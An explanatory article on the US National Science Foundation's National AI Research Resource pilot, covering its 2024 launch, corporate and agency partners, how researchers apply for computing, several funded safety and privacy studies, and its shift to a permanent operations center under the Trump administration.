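# The National AI Research Resource pilot at the US National Science Foundation: leadership, partners and aims since 2024

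## How the pilot began: its aims, leaders and partners at the launch

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot is a US government program that gives researchers and teachers free use of computers, datasets and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds scientific research, launched it on 24 January 2024 as a trial of a larger, permanent NAIRR. Successful applicants receive an allocation rather than money: hours on a supercomputer, credits with a cloud computing company or access to a commercial AI model. Some of these resources come from supercomputers that NSF and other agencies already fund. Companies and nonprofits contribute the rest as services or staff time.

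### Why researchers lacked access

Training an AI model takes large amounts of data and long runs on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Few universities own many of them. The pilot grew out of a plan by an expert panel, the NAIRR Task Force. The plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), cites published estimates of the cost of training a language model. A model with 110 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) cost about $50,000, one with 340 million about $200,000, and one with 1.5 billion about $1.6 million. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

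The task force found that access to computing and data on this scale had become concentrated in large companies, rich universities and national laboratories. It blamed this concentration for the loss of leading researchers from universities to a few corporations, and for a fall in the number of new AI companies even though private investment in AI had more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion. It also blamed the concentration for the narrow pool of people in the field, where women earned only about 20 percent of North American AI doctorates in 2020. Scarce computing is a weak explanation for that figure, since by the same estimate women earned about 20 percent of all computer science doctorates.

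### The 2020 Act and the task force

In the NSF article *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, Bates traces the idea for NAIRR to a letter to the research community that called for national AI infrastructure. Congress took up the idea in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which defines NAIRR as a system that offers researchers and students computing power, government and other datasets stored close to that computing, teaching tools and user support. The Act told NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to form a task force to judge whether NAIRR was feasible and advisable and to draw up a roadmap, but it did not create the system itself.

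The task force had 12 members, a third each from government, universities and private organizations, and worked from June 2021 until April 2023. OSTP's co-chair was first Lynne Parker, founding director of its National AI Initiative Office, and from August 2022 Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a policy adviser in the same office. NSF's co-chair was Erwin Gianchandani for the first few months and, from October 2021, Manish Parashar, who ran NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, the office for research computing, data and networks. The other members included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Dan Stanzione of the Texas Advanced Computing Center, Andrew Moore of Google Cloud and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI. Google and the Allen Institute later became donors to the pilot.

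After 11 public meetings and an interim report in May 2022, the task force published its plan on 24 January 2023 (*National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report*, 2023). It proposed a federation of many computers and data stores that researchers would reach through a single web portal. One agency would serve as administrative home, and most task force members chose NSF. That agency would pay an independent, nongovernmental operator to run the portal, support users and coordinate suppliers. Other agencies would fund the machines and data and sit on a steering committee to set the direction. Suppliers would compete every two years for six-year awards, so about a third of the equipment would turn over each time.

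The NAIRR Task Force divided the work into four phases:

- In the first year Congress would authorize NAIRR and appropriate money for it, and the agencies would choose the operator.
- The operator would then hire staff, write its policies, build the portal and bring in the first suppliers.
- Researchers would get their first access no later than 21 months after the start.
- By the fourth year NAIRR would be running at full capacity, with regular replacement of older machines.

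For first access, the task force aimed to provide 48 to 60 million hours on servers with four GPUs each, enough to give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each. It also wanted at least one machine able to train a model with a trillion parameters. It estimated that the whole resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

This plan included the pilot as an option. Because the full system would take time to build, the task force suggested giving existing computing centers extra money to serve AI researchers right away. The pilot would run while the full system was being built and wind down in the second year, once NAIRR was fully operational.

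### The executive order and the launch

Congress had not funded NAIRR when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. The order directed NSF to launch a pilot within 90 days. NSF reported at the time that the pilot was to combine federal and private contributions. Agencies, academics and companies met at NSF on 7 November to start designing it. NSF opened the pilot on 24 January 2024, four days before the deadline and exactly one year after the task force's report.

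NSF's launch announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, named 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies as partners. It described the pilot as a proof of concept that should attract the investment needed for the full NAIRR. The pilot, a stopgap in the task force's plan, was thus the whole program for the time being, and NSF had to use it to make the case for a successor.

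Sethuraman Panchanathan, a computer scientist who directed NSF until he resigned in April 2025, argued for the pilot at its launch mainly on grounds of national competitiveness. He said the United States had to create opportunities across the country to keep its lead in AI, and that a broader base of researchers would help it shape international standards as well as its own economy. He told reporters that NAIRR could "change the trajectory of our country's approach to AI", according to AFCEA, an association for defense communications and technology. A year before the launch, he and Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP, had signed the letter that presented the task force's plan to the president and Congress.

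Katie Antypas, Parashar's successor at the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, was responsible for building the pilot. She came from the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), a supercomputing center at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. She started there in 2006 as a consultant to users, and later led the project that deployed the Cori supercomputer in 2017, headed the data department and became division deputy. Berkeley Lab described the NSF post as an assignment of a few years, during which she remained a laboratory employee. She told the laboratory that bringing in scientific communities with no experience of large-scale computing had been one of her most rewarding jobs, and that she expected this to help at NSF. DeBlanc-Knowles provided continuity with the task force. She spoke to reporters at the launch and was a member of NSF's pilot team by April 2024.

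### Goals and focus areas

*Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)* (Antypas, 2024), a talk to a supercomputing forum in April, set out four goals for NAIRR: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent in AI, improve US capacity for AI research and development, and advance trustworthy AI. Antypas took them almost unchanged from the task force. The same four goals appear in *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Overview* (Antypas and Suarez, 2024), a presentation from July. NSF has since revised them. Both sets of slides include a note that Congress had appropriated no money for NAIRR.

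NSF had narrower aims for the pilot itself. The pilot was meant to demonstrate the value of the concept, support new kinds of AI research while reaching a broad range of people, and provide experience that would improve the full system's design. Antypas hoped eventually to support up to 400 projects, according to the IAPP's *US NSF launches AI research compendium project with industry backers*. The first research themes were the safety, reliability, security and privacy of AI, along with medicine, farming, water and power grids, manufacturing, and the environment.

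NSF organized the work in four focus areas:

- NAIRR Open runs the portal and the allocation of computing, data and models for research that needs no special protection.
- NAIRR Secure, under the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE), serves research on sensitive data such as medical records, which needs extra privacy and security controls.
- NAIRR Software works on making programs and tools run across the many different systems in the pilot.
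- NAIRR Classroom provides teaching resources, training and outreach.

The open and secure areas correspond to two zones in the task force's design. Because the resource is federated, a researcher who moves a project from a university supercomputer to a commercial cloud may have to rework it for different software. The software area addresses this problem.

A survey that NSF opened at the launch gives some idea of who wanted the resource. It drew about 1,000 responses from nearly every state. In interim results that Antypas presented, 29 percent of the answers about intended use concerned applying AI to another field, 22 percent research on AI itself and 18 percent teaching. One respondent wrote of university computing, "We barely have enough to train the smallest models." Another group was only beginning to use AI and wanted guidance. Respondents chose to take part, so they were probably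 more interested in the pilot than the average academic. Still, their answers suggest that processor time alone would not have met all their needs.

### What the partners pledged

Federal agencies offered computers, data and advice. DOE pledged time on Summit, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, and access to experimental AI hardware. NIH offered biomedical datasets, some under controlled access, and platforms for analyzing them. NASA promised datasets for developing models and tutorials on adapting models to new tasks. The Department of Agriculture contributed its 2022 farm census, and the patent office contributed its records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology offered expertise in testing AI and managing its risks. NSF contributed supercomputers it already funded at universities. Antypas and Suarez listed ten agency-funded systems in July 2024, nine at university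 centers and one at DOE's Argonne National Laboratory.

The largest private pledges were for cloud computing. NVIDIA, which designs most of the GPUs used in AI, promised $30 million, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud service. NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot* describes the $30 million as technology contributions over two years. Microsoft promised $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud platform, along with access to OpenAI's models through Azure.

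NSF's program page lists 28 nongovernmental partners, three more than at the launch, and gives dollar values for the pledges of seven of them.

| Partner | Value of pledge | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million | Cloud computing, software licenses, training workshops |
| Microsoft | $20 million | Azure cloud credits |
| Datavant | $2.6 million | Tools for linking health records without exposing identities |
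| Vocareum | $2.4 million | Online notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million | Model credits and ChatGPT accounts |
| Omidyar Network | $500,000 | Computing, staff time and expertise |
| OpenMined | Up to $500,000 | Cloud credits for work on sensitive data |

These pledges add up to $57.25 million, or $55.5 million without the two for which NSF gives only an upper limit. NVIDIA and Microsoft account for 87 percent of the total. None of it is a plain cash grant, and the total depends on the price put on each service, which may be well above what it costs the company to supply.

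The other 21 partners' contributions are listed without a dollar figure, though some include a quantity. Anthropic offered 10 researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model through an API, which lets their own software query the model. Amazon Web Services agreed to support at least 20 projects with cloud credits, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, offered 100 small computing grants. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, pledged 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one chip) toward training a model for science. Other offers were less specific. Meta offered to collaborate with researchers on its Llama models, Intel and AMD offered technical help with their hardware, and the Allen Institute for AI pointed users to data and models it already published openly.

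Voltage Park, a cloud company, joined after Panchanathan had left and offered one million hours on NVIDIA's H100 processors, one of the largest quantified offers. NSF announced the offer with a promise of expert support. It equals about half of one percent of the task force's target for first access, which works out to between 192 and 240 million GPU-hours. The comparison is rough because an H100 does more work in an hour than older chips do, but even this large donation was far below the scale of the original plan.

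The first call for research projects, which closed on 1 March 2024, did not yet offer the private contributions, and Antypas planned to add them in a second call in late April. By that autumn, Bates wrote, NSF had made more than 150 awards and was matching researchers to resources from NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, SambaNova Systems, OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Vocareum. A University of Michigan team, for example, was using NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI services together to search for energy-storage materials. Bates did not say how much researchers had used from each partner, so the $57 million is still a total of promised contributions. NSF's page still lists Hewlett Packard Enterprise's offer, which includes supercomputer time, as a "proposed contribution".

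### The objection about dependence on large companies

Critics had opposed NAIRR long before any company pledged anything. In October 2021 AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, urged the task force to recommend against shared computing infrastructure altogether. They published their comment under the title *Democratize AI?*

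The institutes argued that a few technology companies control the computing on which large-scale AI depends, and that no independent body could build an equivalent in the short or medium term. NAIRR would therefore have to license it from those companies. This would bring them revenue and, because they also supply the software environments researchers work in, influence over how AI research is done. The institutes pointed out that supporters of the plan were fairly open about this. John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, had said that a government supercomputer center would be obsolete within a few years. The institutes wanted the money to go to scholarships, research on AI's social harms and NSF's existing AI institutes. Meredith Whittaker, a cofounder of AI Now, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue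 National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*.

Google's Andrew Moore, a member of the task force, replied in FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR* that none of the large companies thought one firm should be the only supplier. IBM recommended a federation that combined several kinds of computing. Both answers address monopoly, but most of the objection remains, because the large companies sharing the work would still be the ones the critics had in mind.

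The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force, which consulted outside experts including Kate Crawford of AI Now, wanted the federal government to be NAIRR's principal sponsor and main funder. It called for at least 18 suppliers, with university and government machines alongside commercial clouds. Companies could donate services, but the system would not depend on donations.

The pilot partly supports both sides. Ten publicly funded systems were available within six months, so the critics had underestimated what institutions outside the technology industry could provide, at least for projects of moderate size. The companies' contributions were also gifts, so "subsidy" poorly describes that part of the program. But the federal appropriation that was supposed to keep donors in a secondary role had not arrived by the launch, and two companies supplied most of the contributions with a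 stated value. Antypas and Suarez warned applicants that there was "no guarantee of future availability" of resources during the pilot. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of AI Now, was still questioning the program's aims that spring in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

NSF gave donors no formal authority over the pilot. Only federal agencies and the White House had seats on its steering committee, while outside partners could give advice through a forum. But a company that donates its products or services still has influence, because it chooses what to offer and can limit who uses it. Anthropic, for example, offered Claude only for climate research. Under the task force's plan, by contrast, agencies and peer reviewers would have decided which projects received support.

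## Who got access, and what safety research received

Companies choose what to offer the pilot, but they do not pick most of the projects. Reviewers judge each research proposal, and then a committee looks for a computer, cloud account or model to match it.

### How a request becomes an allocation

Applicants must work at a US-based university, nonprofit, government agency, federally funded research center, or a startup or small business with a federal grant. Applicants need not be US citizens unless a particular resource requires it. The project must involve AI. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* also says applicants should have their own funding for the research, because the pilot supplies only infrastructure. This rule favors people who already hold grants.

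Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, explained the process to prospective applicants in September 2025. Both work at Internet2, a networking consortium of universities. They described four kinds of project, and the pilot added sandboxes the following January:

- A start-up project uses one resource for up to three months. The applicant fills in an online form, can attach a one-page description, and gets an answer within two weeks. Many teams need this step to measure how much computing their full project will take.
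- A research project lasts up to 12 months and requires a proposal of no more than three pages, plus a CV and references.
- A classroom project gives students in a university course or short training program access to computers or online notebooks. It also requires a three-page proposal.
- A deep partnership is a closer collaboration with a company, which has its own topics, deadlines and review. In 2025 Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in Azure credits for work on drug discovery, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*.
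- A sandbox is an isolated environment for experimenting with AI resources. NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* describes it as open to anyone who wants to explore them.

A research proposal has four parts: the scientific goal, an estimate of the computing and storage needed, the support the team wants from the supplier's staff, and the team's experience. Applicants often fail on the estimate. In one sample that Michael and Middelkoop rated excellent, a team knew from earlier work that training its model once took about 500 GPU-hours. It planned 200 training runs, split the work between two machines, and asked for 50,000 GPU-hours on one and 25,000 hours on the faster AI processors of the other. Another sample came from a public data portal that wanted a year's use of OpenAI's GPT-4o model to answer visitors' questions, at a cost of $16,000. (The prices and quantities in the sample come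 to about $16,500.)

Teams can submit proposals at any time, and the pilot reviews them about once a month. At least two reviewers read each proposal, and many reviewers are volunteers. They consider whether the project fits the pilot's focus areas, has a feasible method and needs the pilot's resources, and whether the team is ready to start. Successful proposals then go to the matching committee, which includes a representative of every supplier. The committee can give a project less than it requested or move it to a different machine. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask the pilot to hide their proposal from the companies.

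The decision takes up to three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Teams that receive access must report on their progress and share their results openly. The portal publishes the lead researcher's name, the project's title and abstract, and the resources awarded.

The pilot sets no upper limit on a research request, so each team's allocation depends largely on supply. In September 2025 three major cloud services were paused: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and NVIDIA's DGX Cloud. DGX Cloud had been the largest single item among the original pledges. Michael and Middelkoop gave no reason for the pause. The supply may have run out, since *NAIRR Program*, a page from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, warned applicants that the pilot might remove resources once projects had claimed them.

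Inexperienced users also have trouble choosing a resource. Sandra Gesing, who heads an association of research software engineers, said in GovTech's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation* that many researchers do not know which one to try first.

### The first round, May 2024

President Biden's order creating the pilot was mainly about making AI safe, secure and trustworthy, and NSF announced at the launch that research on those subjects would come first. The NAIRR Pilot's instructions for the first call listed the kinds of work it wanted:

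- testing and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
- defending models against adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make them fail
- ensuring that models follow societal values and safety guarantees.

This definition of safety is broad enough that work on accuracy alone could qualify. The pilot would also consider projects on health, the environment and education as a second priority. Projects were to finish within six months, half the time allowed now.

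The pilot received more than 150 requests, according to Antypas. On 6 May 2024, NSF and the Department of Energy (DOE) announced the first 35 projects. DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists 27 on NSF-funded systems and eight on DOE systems, which included the Summit supercomputer and Argonne's AI Testbed. Most of the 27 were assigned to Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, according to NCSA, which runs it.

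Panchanathan said that 50 projects had received positive reviews but that the pilot did not have enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. That left about 15 without an allocation in the round. Some of the 35 selected projects dealt with the safety of language models or with privacy, while others mapped thawing permafrost or identified farm pests.

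For one of the safety projects, Chinmay Hegde's team at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering wanted to edit the parameters of models that handle both images and text so that they obey safety rules, without the expense of retraining. The intended uses included self-driving vehicles in construction, mining and farming. The school reported an allocation of 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta, enough to occupy the 800 GPUs listed for the pilot on Delta for about two and a half days.

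Ravi Madduri's team at Argonne used the AI Testbed to study federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without sharing their sensitive data. ALCF's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* gives no figure for that allocation.

A third team, led by Vivek Srikumar at the University of Utah, received 20,000 hours on Delta to study compressed language models. Compression lets a model run on cheaper hardware. Developers either remove some of the model's parameters (pruning) or store them with less numerical precision (quantization). They usually check that the smaller model still predicts text well. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it was also still safe. The Utah group compressed four open models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, in 35 ways each, then tested all 144 models, including the originals, for toxicity, bias, truthfulness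 and general ability.

Heavily pruned models scored as less toxic largely because they no longer wrote proper English and automatic classifiers rated the nonsense as harmless. Most pruning methods left bias unchanged or increased it on questions designed to draw out stereotypes. Quantization preserved the models' overall behavior better, but it could still change how they treated particular groups. One quantized version of Llama 2 scored 9.4 points worse for bias on questions about age and 1.2 points better on those combining race and gender. An average across groups would hide such changes, so the team recommended reporting results for each group separately.

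Xu and colleagues published in July 2024, two months after the award, so they may have begun the work before it. They cited limited resources as a reason for leaving out models with 30 or 70 billion parameters.

### Contributions reserved for safety and testing

NSF's program page lists several partners that promised help specifically with safety or testing. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for using its models in research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts, the only one of these offers with a dollar value. IBM offered datasets and benchmarks for evaluating safety and trust. MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, offered its platform for testing AI systems.

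The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) promised open-source tools for checking autonomous systems and protecting models against adversarial attacks. The advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology was meant to help NSF manage the pilot, so research teams could not request it as a resource.

NSF has published no figures on how much researchers used any of these contributions. The known examples of projects using OpenAI's models are not about safety. Bates described the Michigan team's search for energy-storage materials, and the $16,000 sample request was for a public data service. These projects may not have used the safety credits, since the pilot also offered OpenAI's models through Microsoft. At $16,000 a project, $1 million would cover about 60 projects, but the public record does not show how much of it safety researchers spent. Use of DARPA's tools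 is even harder to trace because they are open source and researchers can use them without an allocation.

Credits for a closed model also limit the safety research a team can do. Researchers can send the model prompts and study its answers, but they cannot examine the calculations that produced them.

### Studying models from the inside

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University, lets researchers inspect the internal computations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It runs the models on shared computers, which helps teams that don't have enough GPUs to run large models themselves. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents the system and its open-source software as tools for auditing and understanding large models, but warns that the same transparency could help people exploit a model's weaknesses.

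NSF funds the fabric through a separate award. The pilot contributes computing, along with DeltaAI, a newer system at Illinois with 456 of NVIDIA's H100 processors. *NAIRR at 2 years*, NSF's progress update from March 2026, still described this work in the future tense, so it is too early to count any findings from it as results of the pilot.

The Hubble project has already produced results on how language models memorize their training data (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, *Hubble*, 2025). It used 200,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, ten times as many hours as the Utah group was allocated. A model that repeats its training data can reveal personal information or reproduce copyrighted text. It can also score well on a test merely because it has seen the answers.

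Researchers who study an existing model often cannot tell whether it memorized a sentence because the sentence was simple or because it appeared many times. The Hubble team, from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, therefore trained its own models in pairs. Both models in a pair learned from the same web text, but one also learned from book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions that the team added. The team chose at random how often each item appeared, from never to 256 times. The eight main models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments.

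When the same material was inserted, models trained on more text memorized less of that material. Larger models memorized items after fewer repetitions. In the privacy tests, the risk depended on what an attacker already knew. When a biography had appeared 16 times in the training data, an attacker who had the rest of it could almost always get the missing detail from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset. The attack worked much less well when the attacker knew only the person's name.

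The team trained six more models to study how the timing of the added text affected retention. The finished model did not retain the text if it appeared only in the first quarter of training, but retained more if it appeared only in the last quarter than if it was spread throughout.

Wei and colleagues therefore recommended diluting sensitive data in a larger training set and placing it early in training. Dilution works if the amount of sensitive data stays fixed, but a developer who collects more of the web will probably collect more personal information too. The evidence on timing comes only from models with 1 billion parameters, and the study's largest training set was much smaller than the 15 trillion tokens used for Meta's Llama 3. Still, the experiment required training many models from scratch, which few university groups could afford, and the team released all of them for others to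 study.

NSF's progress update also describes a University of Louisiana at Lafayette project on the security risks of AI coding assistants. In another of its examples, a Cornell team used a small start-up allocation for KnotGym, a simulated environment in which AI systems manipulate ropes. The team found that the systems could untie simple knots but did worse as the knots became more complex.

### How many projects, and how many on safety

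NSF reported more than 400 research teams in September 2025, more than 600 teams and 6,000 students in March 2026, and more than 800 research projects in September 2026. That same month, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center's figure of about 900 research teams and educators.

The pilot clearly grew, but these figures do not all count the same thing. A researcher can have several projects at once, so 800 projects may represent considerably fewer teams. San Diego's figure includes teachers, whose classes the pilot's portal counts separately. Longterm Wiki's *NSF National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* includes a copy of the portal's home page from 20 March 2026, which shows more than 670 research projects, 67 classroom awards and 23 demonstration projects. NSF also uses the figure of 600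 inconsistently, for teams in its progress update and for projects on its program page.

NSF has not published the share of projects, or of computing, that went to safety research. Two of the five projects highlighted in the progress update concern the security or inner workings of language models, but NSF chose the five to showcase the program. An outsider could classify the awards listed on the portal, but adding up the resources would be difficult because some teams receive GPU-hours and others tokens or dollar credits. The result would also depend on the definition of safety. Hubble counts under the first call's broad wording because it deals with privacy, but a definition limited to keeping AI systems under human control would exclude it and most of the Utah study.

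NSF planned a formal evaluation that might have answered part of this. Its *Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025) proposed to examine the pilot during the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, if resources allowed. NSF would study either the pilot's lessons for designing the full NAIRR or its early results and breakthroughs. The evaluation might not cover safety research at all, because NSF would choose only one of three subject areas: safe, secure and trustworthy AI, human health, or environment and infrastructure.

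NSF proposed using interviews, document reviews and descriptive analysis for the evaluation. It did not propose comparing successful applicants with those it turned down, such as the teams behind the 15 or so well-reviewed projects that were not selected in the first round. Without such a comparison, it will be hard to tell how much of the research would have happened anyway. By early December 2026, NSF had published no results from the evaluation. Internet2's *NAIRR 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) announced a separate report on the program's March conference.

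## From pilot to operations center under the Trump administration

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had created the pilot, when he returned to office in January 2025. The order had been in force for less than 15 months. The White House wrote in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that he had "eliminated the Biden Administration's overreaching and harmful AI policies". NSF nevertheless kept the pilot running.

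### Why the pilot survived

The revocation withdrew an instruction that NSF had carried out a year earlier by launching the pilot. It left in place the 2020 Act that defines NAIRR, as well as the pilot's federal supercomputers and donated services.

The administration could still have told NSF to close the program, but it probably kept the pilot because free computing for researchers also served its goal of American leadership in AI. Panchanathan had made much the same argument at the launch.

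America's AI Action Plan, which Trump released in July 2025, gave NSF a new basis for the work. *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), NSF's call for proposals to run NAIRR, describes the plan as recommending a "lean and sustainable operations capability". The plan also called for NAIRR to keep building partnerships between government and companies, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, which misdates the plan to July 2026.

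The pilot was due to end in January 2026, six months after the plan came out. That month Apon (2026), a program officer in NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, announced "NAIRR Pilot Completed!" in *Resources and Funding Opportunities for Research and Education* and told a university audience that NSF was moving to the full NAIRR. In practice the pilot continued. Researchers could still apply through its portal that spring, and in September NSF was still planning to move parts of the pilot into the permanent system.

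### Who leads NSF and NAIRR

Panchanathan resigned as NSF's director in April 2025, as the agency began terminating large numbers of research grants. Brian Stone, the chief of staff and a 26-year veteran of NSF, has performed the director's duties since then. *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (Zhang, 2026) reports that during that time NSF has terminated more than a thousand additional grants and faced deep proposed budget cuts.

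The terminations followed investigations by the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, which judged the grants too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Government Executive reported that some of the grants funded AI research, including work on detecting deepfakes (faked audio, images or video). Yet the pilot projects Apon presented in January 2026 included a University of Rochester team's use of the Delta supercomputer for research on detecting deepfakes. The cuts could also weaken the pilot, since a team that loses its grant may have nobody left to use its allocation.

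Trump announced in February 2026 that he would nominate Jim O'Neill to lead NSF, and the White House sent the nomination to the Senate on 2 March. O'Neill had been deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services and acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The case for him would rest on his experience in government and in funding science. He spent nearly six years at the health department under President George W. Bush. He later worked as an investor with the Thiel Foundation's Breakout Labs, which funded early work to turn research into products, according to *Challenges await NSF's next director* (McKenzie and Zhang, 2026). His investing experience could be useful in a program that depends on companies.

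Critics objected that he would be the first NSF director who was neither a scientist nor an engineer. Quinn (2026), in *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?*, also noted his part in the administration's disputed changes to childhood vaccination recommendations. Reyes (2026), chief of staff at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in *Trump's Nominee to Run NSF is Unqualified, Conflicted, and a Threat* that the main danger was the administration tightening its control over an agency that Congress had meant to be independent.

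Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, asked the Senate health committee to examine a vaccine study that the CDC had funded during O'Neill's time there. She said the grant had gone to an unqualified group. Two Democratic senators demanded a public hearing before any vote (FedScoop, *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote*, 2026).

The committee never held that hearing. It planned to vote on 18 November 2026 but cancelled the vote after its Republican chair, Bill Cassidy, came out against O'Neill. Cassidy objected to O'Neill's role in the firing of the CDC's previous director and said he had not done enough there to stand up for science (Knott 2026, *Senate Committee Cancels Vote on NSF Director*).

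By early December the Senate had not confirmed O'Neill, and Democrats were due to take control of Congress on 3 January. Stone planned to leave at the end of the year. In an October memo, he told staff that NSF's leaders would work with the White House to find someone to perform the director's duties if O'Neill was not in place by then. Continued White House support may matter more to NAIRR than who leads NSF.

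Who leads NAIRR within NSF is less clear. Antypas directed the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure when NSF announced the call for an operations center in September 2025. In January 2026 Apon told the university audience that Ed Walker would become the office's "federal staff head". But that spring Irina Dolinskaya, who heads NSF's computing directorate, thanked Antypas in an NSF newsletter as the person "who leads the NSF Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure and the NAIRR efforts".

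A change in NSF's staffing rules may explain the overlap. NSF has long borrowed experts from universities and laboratories for senior posts, including Antypas, who came from Berkeley Lab. An NSF spokesperson told AIP, a federation of physics societies, that these experts no longer supervise federal employees following a reorganization. The most plausible reading is that Walker manages the office's federal staff while Antypas directs NAIRR, but the newsletter is the latest public evidence that she was still in charge.

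### How the goals changed

NSF has rewritten all four of NAIRR's goals since Antypas and Suarez presented them in July 2024. The new versions were in the September 2025 call for proposals and were still on NSF's program page in July 2026.

| Goal in 2024 | Goal in 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Spur innovation | Accelerate AI and AI-powered discovery and innovation | Adds the use of AI in other fields |
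| Increase the diversity of talent in AI | Expand the AI workforce and train the next generation of AI researchers and educators | Replaces diversity with numbers and training |
| Improve US capacity for AI research and development | Increase capacity, integration and use of world-class public and private-sector AI resources | Mentions private resources explicitly |
| Advance trustworthy AI | Advance AI interpretability, security and trust | Specifies two areas of research |

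The change from a diversity goal to a workforce goal is the clearest break with the task force, which had wanted NAIRR to bring in groups underrepresented in AI. NSF could meet the new goal by training more people from the same backgrounds as those already in the field. It revised the goal sometime between July 2024 and September 2025, a period that includes the last months of the Biden administration. The revision probably came after January 2025, because the new wording fits the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programs.

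The fourth goal changed less. In its first call for projects, the pilot asked for work on making models easier to interpret and on defending them against attacks. Both still fit the goal easily, but work on bias and privacy now has to fit under the vaguer term "trust".

None of this proves that the pilot began choosing different projects. Privacy research continued, for example. Apon listed a project to generate artificial patient data for cancer research, which would let scientists train models without exposing real records. NSF also still listed OpenAI's offer of up to $250,000 in model access and ChatGPT accounts for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions, but that pledge dates from the pilot phase, and the listing does not show that OpenAI or NSF is still acting on it. A proper test would compare the institutions and subjects that received allocations before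 and after the revision.

NSF also renamed two of the pilot's four focus areas. NAIRR Open became NAIRR for Research, and NAIRR Software became NAIRR Data and Models. NSF says the next phase will make it easier for startups and small businesses to take part.

### The operations center

NSF published its call for an operations center on 2 September 2025, less than two months after the AI Action Plan. It offered a single award of up to $35 million over a maximum of five years, with full proposals due by 4 February 2026. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center, part of the University of California San Diego, announced that it had won the full amount for five years. It will run the center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin.

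The award is a cooperative agreement, under which NSF stays closely involved in the work. A management office within NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure oversees the center.

Frank Würthwein, who heads the San Diego Supercomputer Center, directs the new center. Bruch named Ashley Atkins as his deputy. NSF requires the director to spend more than half his working time on NAIRR, which could be difficult for someone who also runs a supercomputer center. Maytal Dahan leads the Texas side of the work, and Dan Stanzione, a former task force member, heads the Texas center.

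The center has several jobs:

- It will build a single national portal for finding and requesting resources, using software that the Texas center developed for earlier portals.
- It will coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that supply computing, data and models, and make their systems work together.
- It will train and support users and set up a forum where they can elect a chair and board and give feedback.
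- It will set security requirements for users, suppliers and their systems.
- It will plan how to take over the pilot's operations from the separately funded teams that run them now.

NSF also wants the center to connect NAIRR with two NSF data programs. One supports national systems for storing and sharing research data, and the other makes existing scientific datasets more useful for AI. NSF will review the center's performance after two years and can renew the award for another five.

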